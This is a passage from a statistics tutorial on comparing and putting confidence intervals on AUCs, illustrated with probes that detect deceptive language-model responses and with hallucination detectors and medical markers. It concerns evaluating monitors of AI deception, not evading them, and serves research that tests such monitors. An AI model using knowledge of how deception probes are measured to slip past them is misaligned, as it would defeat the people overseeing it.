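For probe A, the sample variances are 0.0208 for the positives and 0.0625 for the negatives. Dividing each by 4 and adding the results gives a variance of 0.0208 and a standard error of 0.144. For probe B, the same steps give a variance of 0.0417 and a standard error of 0.204.

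We compute the covariance the same way, except that for each example we multiply A's deviation by B's instead of squaring one of them. P1 has a placement value 0.125 above the average for probe A and 0.25 above the average for probe B, so it contributes 0.125 × 0.25. P4 is below average for both probes by the same amounts, so it contributes the same product, while P2 and P3 are exactly average for probe B and contribute nothing. The sample covariance of the positives is therefore 0.0625/3 = 0.0208. For the negatives it is 0.0833, mostly because both probes rank N1 far too high. Dividing each by 4 and adding gives Cov(A, B) = 0.0260, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.88 between the AUCs.

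The variance of the difference is then 0.0208 + 0.0417 − 0.0521 = 0.0104, so its standard error is 0.102. This gives z = 0.125/0.102 = 1.22 and a p-value of 0.22. An analyst who ignored the pairing would leave out the 0.0521 and get a standard error of 0.25, a z of 0.5 and a p-value of 0.62.

The same answer can be calculated more directly from the bottom row of the table, which contains the difference between each example's two placement values. These differences have a sample variance of 0.0208 among the positives and the same among the negatives, and 0.0208/4 + 0.0208/4 is again 0.0104. A response that is equally hard for both probes has a difference of zero, however hard it is, so the precision of the comparison depends on how much the differences vary rather than on how much the responses vary in difficulty.

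Eight responses are enough to illustrate the arithmetic but too few for the p-value to be reliable. According to *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (2026), the DeLong test assumes that the two AUCs are jointly normal, which becomes true only as the sample grows. With four positives and four negatives, each AUC moves in steps of 1/16, and each variance estimate comes from four numbers.

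The test's false positive rate can be close to the intended 5% with 50 positives and 50 negatives. Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013), in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, simulated samples of this size for two classifiers with the same true AUC and a correlation of 0.6 between their scores. Using the test at the 0.05 level, they found a false difference in 4.5% to 5.1% of 20,000 trials. The true AUCs were 0.5, 0.76 and 0.86. Many probes have AUCs much closer to 1, where the normal approximation is worse.

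The same researchers point out that the exact variance of an AUC has a third term that DeLong's method leaves out. Because that term is divided by the number of pairs, it matters with 16 pairs but hardly at all with 10,000. Replacing DeLong's estimate with an unbiased one changed the error rates by only a few tenths of a percentage point.

Pairing can greatly reduce the standard error of the difference between two AUCs. In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two language models to predict dementia from medical histories and tested them on the same 853 people. The best versions of the two models had AUCs of 0.849 and 0.839, and a paired DeLong test gave p = 0.235, which implies a standard error of about 0.008 for the difference. If about a fifth of those people developed dementia, as in the full dataset, Hanley and McNeil's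 formula gives each AUC a standard error of about 0.019. Ignoring the pairing would then have given the difference a standard error of about 0.028.

The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.006 to 0.026, so the models might be equally good, or the first might have a real advantage that is larger than the one observed. (Each was also the best of 252 configurations on those same 853 people, a selection that the DeLong test does not take into account.)

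### The paired bootstrap

The bootstrap replaces the variance formula with repeated resampling. In a *paired* bootstrap, each resampled example keeps the scores of both probes. The analyst draws a few thousand resamples and computes the difference between the two AUCs on each. The standard deviation of these differences estimates the standard error of the AUC difference, and the middle 95% form a 95% confidence interval. Resampling examples separately for each probe would lose the covariance between the two AUCs, which is the source of the paired design's advantage.

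Su and colleagues used the DeLong test for AUC and the bootstrap for measures without a convenient variance formula, such as recall. They reused the same bootstrap draws for every model they compared. Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) also used both methods in *Pinocchio*. They trained a small model to predict whether another language model's answers are correct. They used the DeLong test to compare it with simple baselines on 1,953 answers, and a paired bootstrap to compare it with methods that ask the other model the same question many times.

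Analysts can also use the bootstrap to test whether the two probes' true AUCs are equal, which is the same null hypothesis as in the DeLong test. Su and colleagues find the share of resamples in which the difference is zero or negative and the share in which it is zero or positive, then double the smaller share to get a p-value. With a few hundred examples of each class and AUCs that aren't close to 1, the two tests should give similar answers, since both estimate the variation caused by drawing other test examples.

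The bootstrap and DeLong's method disagree on the eight responses, and the bootstrap distribution can be worked out by hand. If we resample four positives and four negatives separately, the difference in AUC depends on only two of the 16 pairs. Probe A correctly ranks P2 above N1 and P4 above N2, while probe B gets both wrong. The probes agree on the other 14 pairs, so no resample can favor probe B. Probe A has the higher AUC in 75% of the possible resamples and the probes tie in the other 25%, which makes the two-sided p-value 0.50. The bootstrap standard error is 0.113, close to DeLong's 0.102, but the bootstrap 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.375, whereas DeLong's runs from −0.075 to 0.325.

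That lower limit is exactly 0 because there are so few examples. A larger sample would probably include some pairs that only probe B ranks correctly, but a bootstrap can't create them. The same thing happens on large test sets when both probes make very few mistakes.

### Paired permutation tests and crossing curves

A paired permutation test needs no normal approximation. For each example, the analyst swaps the two probes' scores with probability 1/2, leaving the label unchanged. She then recomputes the difference in AUC and repeats the procedure many times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the difference is at least as large in absolute value as the observed one. Swapping makes sense only if both sets of scores use the same scale, so if one monitor gives ratings from 1 to 10 and the other gives unbounded probe scores, the analyst should first convert each set to ranks.

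On the eight responses, swapping matters only for P2, P4, N1 and N2, so there are 16 equally likely outcomes. One gives a difference of 0.125, another gives −0.125, and the rest lie closer to zero. The p-value is therefore 2/16, or 0.125, which is the smallest possible for any arrangement of these scores.

The three p-values for the same data are 0.22, 0.50 and 0.125. None is below 0.05, but the spread is a good reason not to rely on any of them with a test set this small.

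The permutation test also has a different null hypothesis. Swapping the probes' scores leaves the distribution of the data unchanged only if the probes are interchangeable, which requires their whole ROC curves to be equal. Two curves can have equal AUCs and still cross. Vickers, Cronin and Begg distinguish the null hypothesis of equal AUCs from that of equal ROC curves in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* (2011). Hanley and McNeil recommended a separate test, with two parameters per curve, for whether the curves differ.

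Suppose probe C ranks three quarters of the deceptive responses above every honest one and the remaining quarter below every honest one. Probe D ranks a quarter of the honest responses above every deceptive one and the rest below every deceptive one. Both have an AUC of 0.75. With no false positives, C detects 75% of the deceptive responses and D detects none. At a false positive rate of 25%, D detects all of them and C still detects 75%.

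Here the true curves differ, but the areas under them are equal. A DeLong test should reject equal areas only at its usual 5% rate, however large the test set. A permutation test based on the total area *between* the curves would detect the difference in a large enough sample, but one based only on the difference in AUC won't reliably detect it, because that difference is close to zero.

A permutation test based on the AUC difference doesn't exactly test whether two probes have equal AUCs. If their ROC curves have different shapes, swapping scores creates hybrids of the two probes. The AUC differences between hybrids may vary more or less than those between the real probes, so the p-value can be too small or too large. For a claim about AUCs, the DeLong test or a paired bootstrap is better when the sample is large enough. The permutation test suits small samples, provided that the researcher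 reports a small p-value as evidence that the probes are not interchangeable, rather than that their AUCs differ.

### Overlapping intervals

Many papers skip all of these tests and look at whether the separate confidence intervals overlap. In *Does the Ranking Hold?*, Mittal and Mittal (2026) tested four ways of detecting hallucinations (false answers) in two small language models, each of which answered 200 trivia questions. None of the four is a probe, but the comparison works the same way. These are the AUCs, with bootstrap 95% intervals:

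| Detector | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Token margin | 0.718 (0.573 to 0.838) | 0.887 (0.815 to 0.946) |
| Lexical baseline | 0.836 (0.746 to 0.908) | 0.873 (0.767 to 0.965) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.691 (0.499 to 0.859) | 0.892 (0.798 to 0.964) |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.723 (0.543 to 0.883) | 0.856 (0.720 to 0.960) |

The lexical baseline measures how many words an answer shares with five other answers to the same question. Semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT use a second model to compare the meanings of the answers. Mittal and Mittal describe the lexical baseline as "statistically tied" with the two more elaborate methods because the intervals overlap.

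On the Llama model, the lexical baseline's AUC is 0.145 higher than semantic entropy's. Judging by the widths of their intervals, the two AUCs have standard errors of about 0.041 and 0.092. If the AUCs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 0.101 and the p-value would be about 0.15. But the AUCs are probably correlated, because both detectors scored the same answers and both measure agreement among sampled answers. If the correlation were above about 0.62, the p-value would be below 0.05.

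That doesn't prove the lexical baseline is better, either. The Llama model answered only 12 of the 200 questions correctly, and the Qwen model 5, so a normal approximation is doubtful. The study can't establish whether the detectors are equally good, although the word "tied" suggests that it can. The researchers have released the score of every answer, so anyone could run a paired test.

Mittal and Mittal also predicted, before the experiment, that the baseline's AUC would fall inside the interval of at least one of the more elaborate methods for at least one of the two models. Writing down a prediction beforehand is good practice, but this one is easier to confirm in a smaller study because the intervals are wider. A real test would have been to predict that the AUCs would differ by less than, say, 0.05, with an interval for the difference narrow enough to show it.

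Their other main finding is that the ranking of the detectors "actively inverts" between the two models, with a rank correlation of −0.80. This conflicts with the claim of a tie, because if the AUCs on each model are too uncertain to separate the detectors, they are also too uncertain to establish that the order reversed. On the Qwen model, all four AUCs lie within 0.036 of each other. With only four detectors, a random order would be at least this close to a complete reversal one time in six.

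The overlap rule goes wrong even when AUCs are independent. Suppose two AUCs each have a standard error of 0.02. Their separate 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the AUCs differ by 0.078. The difference becomes significant much earlier:

| Correlation between the AUCs | Standard error of the difference | Smallest difference with p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.055 |
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.039 |
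| 0.8 | 0.013 | 0.025 |
| 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.018 |

With a correlation of 0.9, the overlap rule would miss any difference between 0.018 and 0.078, and most of the gaps between leading probes in the previous section fall in that range. One example is the gap of 0.037 between Bajwa and Poesio's two best probes on the Roleplaying test set, which would be significant with a correlation above roughly 0.5.

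The medical study *Limited Incremental Value of Six Haemogram-Derived Inflammatory Indices for Detecting Endometrial Carcinoma* (Karacabey Cakmak, Seker Atas and colleagues, October 2026) shows this with real data. It compared six scores, calculated from ordinary blood counts, as tests for cancer of the womb lining and its precursor. The best score had an AUC of 0.621 (0.564 to 0.678) and the worst had 0.510 (0.450 to 0.570). These intervals overlap slightly, but the paired DeLong test gave p = 0.001, which remained significant after correction for all fifteen comparisons between scores. Another score had an AUC of 0.571 (0.511 to 0.630). More than half of its interval overlaps with that of the best score, yet the paired test gave p = 0.018, although this was not significant after the correction.

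If two 95% intervals don't overlap and the covariance of the two AUC estimates isn't negative, the difference is almost always significant at the 0.05 level. Hayes and colleagues note that the interval for their model, 0.847 to 0.879, lies far above that of the best baseline, 0.624 to 0.673. The DeLong test gives p < 0.001 for the difference. That test assumes independent examples, and their test set contains several models' answers to the same questions, but a gap of 0.214 would remain significant even if the true variance were several times as large as estimated.

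A study that compares two probes should report each probe's AUC and the difference between the two AUCs, with a confidence interval for the difference.

### Adding activations to a text classifier

A researcher might want to know whether activations contain information about deception that the text doesn't. She could train one logistic regression on features of the text and another on the same features plus some activations, then compare their AUCs. These classifiers are *nested*, because the first is a special case of the second in which every activation has a weight of zero. Medical researchers also compare nested models when they add a new blood marker to a risk model based on age and symptoms, and statisticians have argued for years about whether the DeLong test is suitable for such comparisons.

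The problem first appeared in puzzling published results, where a new variable significantly predicted the outcome but did not significantly raise the AUC. Vickers and colleagues describe a study in which body mass index significantly predicted high-grade prostate cancer when added to a regression (p = 0.001). But the AUC rose only from 0.718 to 0.725, and the test of that increase gave p = 0.6. Gönen, Seshan and Begg report in *Comparing ROC Curves Derived from Nested Models* that many commentators had noticed the same pattern.

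Vickers and colleagues simulated datasets of 500 patients, with one established predictor and one new one, to find out which test was wrong. They compared the DeLong test with the *likelihood-ratio test*, which measures how much more probable the observed outcomes are under the larger regression than under the smaller one. When the new predictor was useless, the likelihood-ratio test gave a significant result about 5% of the time, as it should, while the DeLong test did so at most 0.6% of the time. The DeLong test was also less likely to detect a useful predictor. In one setting where the two predictors were equally informative, the likelihood-ratio test detected the new one's contribution in 60% of the simulated studies, and the DeLong test in only 12%. The researchers concluded that comparing AUCs has "vastly inferior statistical properties" for this purpose.

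Demler and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2012 and explained why the test fails. If the new predictor is useless, its true weight is zero, so its fitted weight will be close to zero and the two regressions will rank the patients almost identically. As the sample grows, the difference between the AUCs and its estimated standard error shrink towards zero at the same rate, and their ratio does not follow a normal distribution. The DeLong test assumes that it does, so its p-value is wrong. Michael later derived the correct distribution under general conditions in *Inference on the Difference of AUCs Based on Fitted Values*. It is a combination of products of normal variables, and estimating it takes much more work than a DeLong test.

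These simulations fitted the regressions and computed the AUCs on the *same* patients. Chen and colleagues replied that this is a misuse of the DeLong test, which is meant to compare two fixed classifiers on data not used to train them. The test makes no assumption about how the classifiers were trained, so they can be nested. The error rates close to 5% mentioned above come from Chen and colleagues' simulation of this intended use.

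The reply is convincing, and the two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Vickers and colleagues accept the test for comparing two separate diagnostic markers, and they say that AUCs of nested models should come from cross-validation or independent data. Even with a proper test set, adding activations may change the ranking of only a handful of examples. The comparison then depends on those few, and the normal approximation may be poor even if the test set is large.

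The tests also have different null hypotheses. The likelihood-ratio test concerns the weights that a regression would have with unlimited training data, so a significant result means the activations contain *some* additional information. The DeLong test concerns the two classifiers that the researcher trained. The tests can disagree and both be correct. For example, some of a thousand activation features might contain real information about deception, but a classifier trained on 300 examples might still do worse with the features than without them because it fits noise in the others.

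The likelihood-ratio test can be unreliable for probes because they can have many features relative to the number of training examples. Chen and colleagues found that with 16 predictors, 30 positives and 60 negatives, the test's false positive rate for a useless predictor was 10% instead of 5%. An activation vector can have thousands of numbers. If there are more features than training examples, a logistic regression can usually fit the training labels perfectly, which makes the test meaningless.

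A researcher can avoid this by first reducing the activations to one number. She trains an ordinary probe on one part of the data and freezes it. On a second part, she fits a logistic regression on the text classifier's score and the probe's score, and uses the likelihood-ratio test to check whether the probe's score adds anything. On a third part, she uses a DeLong test or a paired bootstrap to compare the AUC of this combination with that of the text classifier alone. All the weights are fixed by then, so the objection about nested models no longer applies.

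The study of blood scores shows how to report such an analysis. Karacabey Cakmak and colleagues started with a model based on age, menopausal status, the thickness of the womb lining, diabetes and high blood pressure, which had an AUC of 0.882. They added each blood score in turn, used the likelihood-ratio test to test whether it contributed anything, and reported the change in AUC to show how much. No score improved the model significantly. The largest increase in AUC was 0.0042, with a 95% interval from −0.0027 to 0.0111. That interval is far narrower than the one for the original model's AUC (0.844 to 0.919), because nested models rank most patients in nearly the same order.

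They had decided that an AUC increase below 0.02 would not matter to doctors, though they chose this threshold after seeing the results of an earlier version of the analysis. The interval lies entirely below this threshold, which is much better evidence that the blood scores add little than a p-value above 0.05 would be. They caution that the interval is approximate, because nobody had checked how well DeLong intervals work for nested models when the new predictor is useless. Validation supported their conclusion, since adding four of the scores together raised the AUC by 0.0064 on the patients used to fit the model but by only 0.0010 in cross-validation.

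## Can an interval be trusted when the test set is small?

The usual 95% interval, the AUC plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, goes wrong on the eight responses from the first section. Probe A had an AUC of 0.875 with a DeLong standard error of 0.144, so its interval runs from 0.59 to 1.16, even though an AUC cannot exceed 1. The lower limit is also a problem. It is above 0.5, which suggests that the probe beats chance, but the exact test gave p = 0.11. *Confidence intervals of the Mann-Whitney parameter* addresses this kind of conflict, in which existing intervals for the AUC can disagree with the Mann-Whitney test although both concern the same quantity.

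Eight responses make a very small test set, but real test sets can be small too. Bajwa and Poesio used one with 27 examples per class, and McKenzie and colleagues used one with 43.

### Why normal intervals fail near 1

A probe with a true AUC of 0.97 can score at most 0.03 higher on any test set, but on a small one it can easily score 0.1 lower. Its AUC on a small test set will usually be a little too high and occasionally far too low. An interval should therefore extend further below the estimate than above it, unlike a symmetric interval.

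The standard error is another problem because it is also an estimate, and when the AUC is near 1, it depends on a handful of misranked examples. Suppose one subtle lie in a test set scores below most of the honest responses. It lowers the AUC and raises the standard error. If the sample had not included that lie, the AUC would be higher and the interval narrower. Test sets that miss such examples by chance therefore give the narrowest intervals, and the true AUC tends to lie below those intervals.

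*Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (Tasche, 2009) reports simulations of bank credit ratings in which the positives were borrowers who defaulted and the true AUC was 0.714. One simulated sample had five defaulters, nearly all with bad ratings. Its AUC was 0.952, and its normal interval, from 0.900 to 1.000, missed the true value. The four other samples of this size listed in the paper had AUCs between 0.63 and 0.69. Their intervals were 0.45 to 0.65 wide, and all four contained the true value.

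Some programs cut the interval off at 1. This removes the impossible values but doesn't change the lower limit, which is usually the one that's wrong.

### The smaller class limits precision

DeLong's variance formula has one term for each class, and collecting more negatives shrinks only the negatives' term. If a test set has 20 positives and 20 negatives and the two terms are equal, adding 20 more of each would halve the variance, the same reduction as adding an unlimited number of negatives alone.

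The benefit of extra negatives can be smaller still. For a true AUC of 0.9 and 20 positives, Hanley and McNeil's approximation gives a standard error of 0.051 with 20 negatives and 0.046 with 2,000. (The smaller class isn't always the bottleneck to the same degree. With 200 positives and 20 negatives, the approximation gives 0.025, because it assumes that the scores of positives vary more.)

A shortage of positives also makes the intervals less reliable. Tasche kept the number of non-defaulters at 250 and varied the number of defaulters. For each number he simulated 100 samples and counted how many 95% intervals contained the true AUC, which was about 0.71. He did this for continuous scores and for ratings with 17 grades:

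| Positives | Continuous scores: normal | Continuous scores: bootstrap | 17 grades: normal | 17 grades: bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88 | 82 | 81 | 74 |
| 10 | 87 | 86 | 91 | 88 |
| 15 | 92 | 88 | 90 | 87 |
| 20 | 95 | 95 | 93 | 90 |
| 50 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 94 |

With only 100 samples per entry, a method with true coverage of 95% would often score anywhere from 91 to 99, so small differences mean little. But coverage is clearly too low with five positives, and the bootstrap did worse there than the normal interval, partly because five examples can be resampled in only 126 distinct ways, compared with 92,378 for ten.

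Tasche used the "basic" bootstrap, which reflects the distribution of resampled AUCs around the estimate. The more common percentile interval takes the middle 95% of that distribution without reflecting it. The difference matters when the AUC is near 1, because reflection wrongly puts the long tail on the upper side. His results therefore don't show how well a percentile interval would perform for a probe with a high AUC.

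### Three better intervals

One remedy is to build the interval on a scale that has no upper limit. The *logit* of an AUC is ln(AUC / (1 − AUC)), which is 0 for an AUC of 0.5 and grows without bound as the AUC approaches 1. The interval on this scale is

logit(AUC) ± 1.96 × SE / (AUC × (1 − AUC))

where SE is the ordinary standard error, usually DeLong's. Converting each limit x back with 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) gives an interval that always lies between 0 and 1 and reaches further down than up when the AUC is above 0.5. *Continuous diagnostic tests*, a chapter of an online textbook, recommends it for accurate tests. For probe A, it runs from 0.35 to 0.99. This interval includes 0.5 and so agrees with the exact test.

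The *modified Wald interval* needs no individual scores. Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014), in *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve (AUC)*, proposed it for readers who have only a published AUC and the total number of examples, n:

AUC ± 1.96 × √(AUC × (1 − AUC) / (0.75n − 1))

An optional continuity correction widens the interval by 1/(2n) on each side. Apart from the 0.75 and the −1, the formula is the textbook interval for a proportion, such as the share of questions a model answers correctly. The 0.75 accounts for an AUC being less precise than a proportion based on the same number of examples. When both equal 0.5, the variance is about 0.33/n for an AUC on a balanced test set and 0.25/n for a proportion.

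*Confidence intervals for an effect size measure based on the Mann–Whitney statistic* (Newcombe, 2005) compared several methods and recommended a modification of Hanley and McNeil's for continuous scores. R Documentation's manual page for *wmwTest*, a program that implements a general version of the modification, describes it as "score-type". A score-type interval contains every candidate AUC that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed AUC, where the standard error is calculated as if the candidate were the true AUC. Lower candidates have larger standard errors, so this interval also extends further below the observed AUC than above it.

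We can compare them on a small test set in which a probe scores 20 deceptive and 20 honest responses. Eighteen of the deceptive responses outscore every honest one, another outscores 14 of the 20, and the last outscores 10. That makes 6 + 10 = 16 misranked pairs out of 400, so the AUC is 0.96.

The placement values of the positives are 1 (eighteen times), 0.7 and 0.5, with a sample variance of 0.0162. Those of the negatives are 0.9 (six times), 0.95 (four times) and 1 (ten times), with a sample variance of 0.0020. The variance of the AUC is 0.0162/20 + 0.0020/20 = 0.00091, and its standard error is 0.030. On the logit scale, the AUC is ln(24) = 3.18 and the standard error is 0.030/(0.96 × 0.04) = 0.79. The interval on the logit scale runs from 1.64 to 4.72, which converts back to an AUC of 0.837 to 0.991.

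| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Normal, DeLong variance | 0.901 to 1.019 |
| Modified Wald | 0.889 to 1.031 |
| Modified Wald with continuity correction | 0.876 to 1.044 |
| Logit, DeLong variance | 0.837 to 0.991 |
| Score-type, Hanley and McNeil's formula | 0.831 to 0.991 |

The logit and score-type intervals are nearly identical, even though they use different variance formulas. The normal interval's lower limit is 0.06 to 0.07 higher than theirs.

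These results depend heavily on two responses. If the worst-ranked lie had been an easy one, the AUC would have been 0.985, the standard error would have fallen from 0.030 to 0.016, and the normal interval would have started at 0.954. The logit interval would have started at 0.889. Its lower limit is less sensitive to the change, but one response out of 40 still moves it by 0.05.

### How often the intervals contain the true AUC

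Kottas and colleagues simulated test sets with 40, 100 and 200 examples, half of them positive, and true AUCs of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The scores followed normal distributions with equal spread. They computed most of the intervals on 10,000 simulated test sets per setting.

In a simulation with 20 examples of each class and a true AUC of 0.9, three common 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 90% of the time. The normal interval with a DeLong-type variance, which the statistics program SAS reports, had 89% coverage, and an interval with an older variance estimate had 88%. An interval that assumes normally distributed scores did best, at 90%. The simulated scores were normally distributed, so a wrong assumption about them can't explain the shortfall. All three intervals are symmetric, and they reached 95% coverage only with 200 examples and a true AUC of 0.7.

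The logit interval did much better. Its coverage was at most 96% with 40 examples and about 95% with 100 or 200. The modified Wald interval had 93% to 94% coverage with 40 examples. Adding the continuity correction made it about as good as the logit interval on small test sets but too wide on large ones, with coverage as high as 98%.

These results differ from Tasche's, where normal intervals did well with only 20 positives, because the true AUC there was about 0.71. At that value, there are plenty of misranked pairs from which to estimate the variance, and the AUC is far from its upper limit of 1.

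The modified Wald interval's most important weakness for probe studies is that it ignores class balance. When Kottas and colleagues simulated one positive for every nine negatives, its median coverage fell to 76%, or 78% with the correction, while the logit interval's was slightly below 95%. Mittal and Mittal's lexical baseline had an AUC of 0.836 on a test set with only 12 correct answers out of 200. The modified Wald interval would extend 0.06 to either side of that AUC, while Hanley and McNeil's formula, which uses both class sizes, gives 0.09. Anyone re-analysing a published AUC should use the class sizes if the paper gives them.

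Shu and Zou's *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies* (2022) also supports the logit interval. To check their sample size formulas, they simulated 10,000 datasets in each of many settings and computed logit intervals with DeLong variances. Coverage was close to 95% in every setting, including the smallest, which had 63 examples.

They also tested an interval for the difference Δ between two AUCs, which can lie anywhere from −1 to 1. The transformation is ln((1 + Δ)/(1 − Δ)), and the standard error on the new scale is 2 × SE/(1 − Δ²). Coverage was again close to 95%, with as few as 56 examples. For probes A and B, whose AUCs differed by 0.125, the transformation changes the interval only from (−0.075, 0.325) to (−0.077, 0.318), because 0.125 is far from both limits of Δ. Every simulated comparison had a true difference of 0.2, so the results are little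 evidence of how the interval performs for two probes with AUCs of, say, 0.98 and 0.99.

The two simulation studies contradict each other on whether the logit interval is reliable when the scores of one class are more spread out than those of the other. Kottas and colleagues report that it is unreliable, with median coverage falling to 89% when the positives were half as spread out as the negatives. Shu and Zou tested the same ratio and found no such problem.

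Shu and Zou are probably right, since DeLong's variance doesn't assume equal spreads. The results of Kottas and colleagues are also inconsistent with each other. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, halving the spread of the positives should give intervals of the same width as doubling it, because reversing the sign of every score, swapping the labels and rescaling turns one case into the other. But Kottas and colleagues found wider intervals when the positives were less spread out and narrower ones when they were more spread out. The most likely explanation is that their simulated scores did not have the intended AUC in these cases. Their main results use equal spreads and don't have this problem.

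Newcombe's recommendation doesn't conflict with the others, because Kottas and colleagues left his method out of their comparison. Neither they nor Shu and Zou simulated single AUCs much above 0.9, which is a larger gap in this evidence. Many probes have higher AUCs, and at a true AUC of 0.98 even the logit interval may depend on one or two misranked examples.

### When the probe makes no mistakes

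If every positive outscores every negative, the estimated AUC is 1 and most interval methods fail. All placement values equal 1, so DeLong's variance is zero and the normal interval runs from 1 to 1. The bootstrap interval does too, as it did for three of Bajwa and Poesio's probes. The logit interval is undefined because the logit of 1 is infinite. When Kottas and colleagues simulated 10,000 test sets with 40 examples and a true AUC of 0.9, only 14 had an estimated AUC of 1, but this becomes common for better probes.

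Software can get the interval wrong. Anderson (2009), in *Roctab and binomial exact confidence interval*, asked a mailing list how to interpret Stata's output for 109 observations with an AUC of 1.0000. Stata reported a standard error of 0.0000 and an "exact" 95% interval from 0.00023 to 0.05006. This is the correct interval for a proportion with one success in 109 trials, so Stata had apparently treated the AUC of 1 as a count of 1.

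A simple argument gives a lower limit that is always valid for independent examples. Pair each positive with a different negative until the smaller class, with m examples, runs out. The m pairs are independent, and the probe ranks each one correctly with a probability no greater than its true AUC, θ. A perfect result requires all m pairs to be correct, which has a probability of at most θᵐ. A 95% interval leaves out values of θ for which such a good result would have a probability below 2.5%, so the lower limit is

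0.025^(1/m)

For 20 positives and 20 negatives, this is 0.832. These are the lower limits of the other methods for the same perfect result:

| Method | Lower limit |
|---|---|
| Normal, bootstrap, or modified Wald | 1 |
| Logit | Undefined |
| Modified Wald with continuity correction | 0.988 |
| Wilson interval for a proportion, n = 40 | 0.912 |
| Score-type, Hanley and McNeil's formula | 0.899 |
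| Independent pairs | 0.832 |

When the AUC is 1, the continuity correction still gives an interval, which Kottas and colleagues mention as an advantage. But the lower limit is then always 1 − 1/(2n), which is far too high to be useful. The Wilson and score-type limits are usable, though they rely on approximations that are least accurate here.

The limit from independent pairs is realistic for a probe with a blind spot, though it may look too cautious. Suppose a probe ranks 90% of lies above every honest response and the other 10%, which are of a different kind, below every honest response. Its true AUC is 0.9. A sample of 20 lies has a 12% chance of including none of the difficult kind, and the probe's AUC in that sample would be 1. Score-type intervals that use Hanley and McNeil's approximation assume smooth score distributions without such a blind spot.

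Another option is to smooth the scores before computing the interval. Feng's *Package {auRoc}* provides methods that replace each score with a small bell curve. The smoothed distributions overlap slightly even if the scores don't, so the interval no longer collapses, but its width depends partly on how wide the analyst makes the curves. Smoothing didn't help in Tasche's simulations with five defaulters, where coverage was 81% with smoothing and 82% without it.

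Bajwa and Poesio's perfect AUCs came from about 61 pairs of examples. If the examples were independent, the lower limit of the interval would be 0.94. A paper could report this as "AUC 1.000 (0.94 to 1.00)", which is still an impressive result.

Perfect separation also distorts comparisons between probes. Suppose a new probe perfectly separates the 40 responses above, on which the old probe had an AUC of 0.96. The new probe's placement values are all 1, so they add nothing to the variance of the difference, and their covariance with the old probe's values is zero. The DeLong interval for the difference, −0.02 to 0.10, therefore reflects only the uncertainty about the old probe, as if the new probe's true AUC were known to be exactly 1.

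### Bootstrap samples with only one class

An ordinary bootstrap draws examples without regard to their labels, so if there are very few positives, some resamples will contain none and their AUC will be undefined. This happened in *Intention Collapse* (Vera, 2026), which trained probes to predict from a language model's activations whether it would answer a question correctly. Each test set had 40 questions. On one set of multiple-choice mathematics questions, a Mistral model answered only 13 of 200 correctly, so the 40 test questions probably included two or three positives. Vera reports an AUC of 0.74 for that probe, without an interval.

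If k of the 40 examples are positive, a resample contains no positives with probability (1 − k/40)⁴⁰. This is 13% for two positives and 4% for three, so at least dozens of Vera's 1,000 resamples would have had only one class. Many programs return no interval if the AUC is undefined in even one resample.

The usual solution is a *stratified* bootstrap, which resamples the positives and negatives separately to keep both class sizes fixed. But it can't make up for having too few positives. Three positives can be resampled in only ten distinct ways. A single positive can be resampled in only one, so the bootstrap leaves out the variation between positives entirely. DeLong's method can't be used with a single positive either, because it divides by n₊ − 1.

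Vera correctly notes that the missing interval doesn't affect the AUC of 0.74, but without one, readers might take the number more seriously than they should. With three positives and 37 negatives, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of 0.17. The logit interval runs from 0.33 to 0.94, which is rough but more informative than a dash in a table.

### From accuracy to AUC

Researchers who evaluate language models have had a similar debate about accuracy. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against using normal intervals for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions. These intervals rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent values approximately follows a normal distribution. Many evaluations are now too small for this approximation because good questions in specialized fields are expensive to write.

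Their simulation drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1. For each accuracy, they generated 200 datasets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. At 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and the bootstrap's coverage was also below 95%. The Wilson interval, a score-type interval for proportions, did well at every size. So did a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely and then updates on the answers. For a model that answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly, the normal interval runs from 1 to 1, while the Wilson and Bayesian intervals both have a lower limit of 0.84.

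The 92.5% figure is an average over all accuracies and understates the problem for very good models. A model with a true accuracy of 98% has a 13% chance of answering 100 questions without a mistake. When that happens, the normal interval excludes the true accuracy, so its coverage can't be higher than 87%.

Bowyer and colleagues agree that normal intervals are fine when there is enough data, but they argue that it is hard to know in advance how much is enough. They add that the better methods are just as easy to use and no worse on large datasets. They deliberately give no exact cutoff.

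The normal interval fails for AUC for the same reasons they give, and the 88% to 90% coverage that Kottas and colleagues found is similar to what one would expect for a high accuracy. But "a few hundred datapoints" can't be read as a total for an AUC, because the number of examples in each class also matters. A test set of 1,000 examples is small if only 15 are positive.

Their remedies, the Wilson and Bayesian intervals, are harder to apply to an AUC because they need counts of independent successes and failures, which an AUC doesn't provide. A test with 20 examples of each class has 400 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent, and treating them as if they were would make the interval far too narrow. If all 400 were ranked correctly, the Wilson interval would start at 0.990. Kottas and colleagues tried using the total number of examples instead. The Wilson interval's coverage was then close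 to 95% for a true AUC of 0.9 but fell to 92% for lower AUCs, where an AUC is less precise than a proportion from the same number of examples. A Bayesian interval for an AUC would need a model of how the scores are distributed, which takes more work and adds assumptions.

Normal intervals for AUC become accurate as the number of examples in each class grows, because AUC's error is close to a sum of two averages, as DeLong's method assumes. Bowyer and colleagues also write that the central limit theorem can't be used at all for metrics that aren't simple averages, which would be too strong a claim for AUC. Their example is the F₁ score, which combines the share of flagged examples that are truly positive with the share of positives that get flagged.

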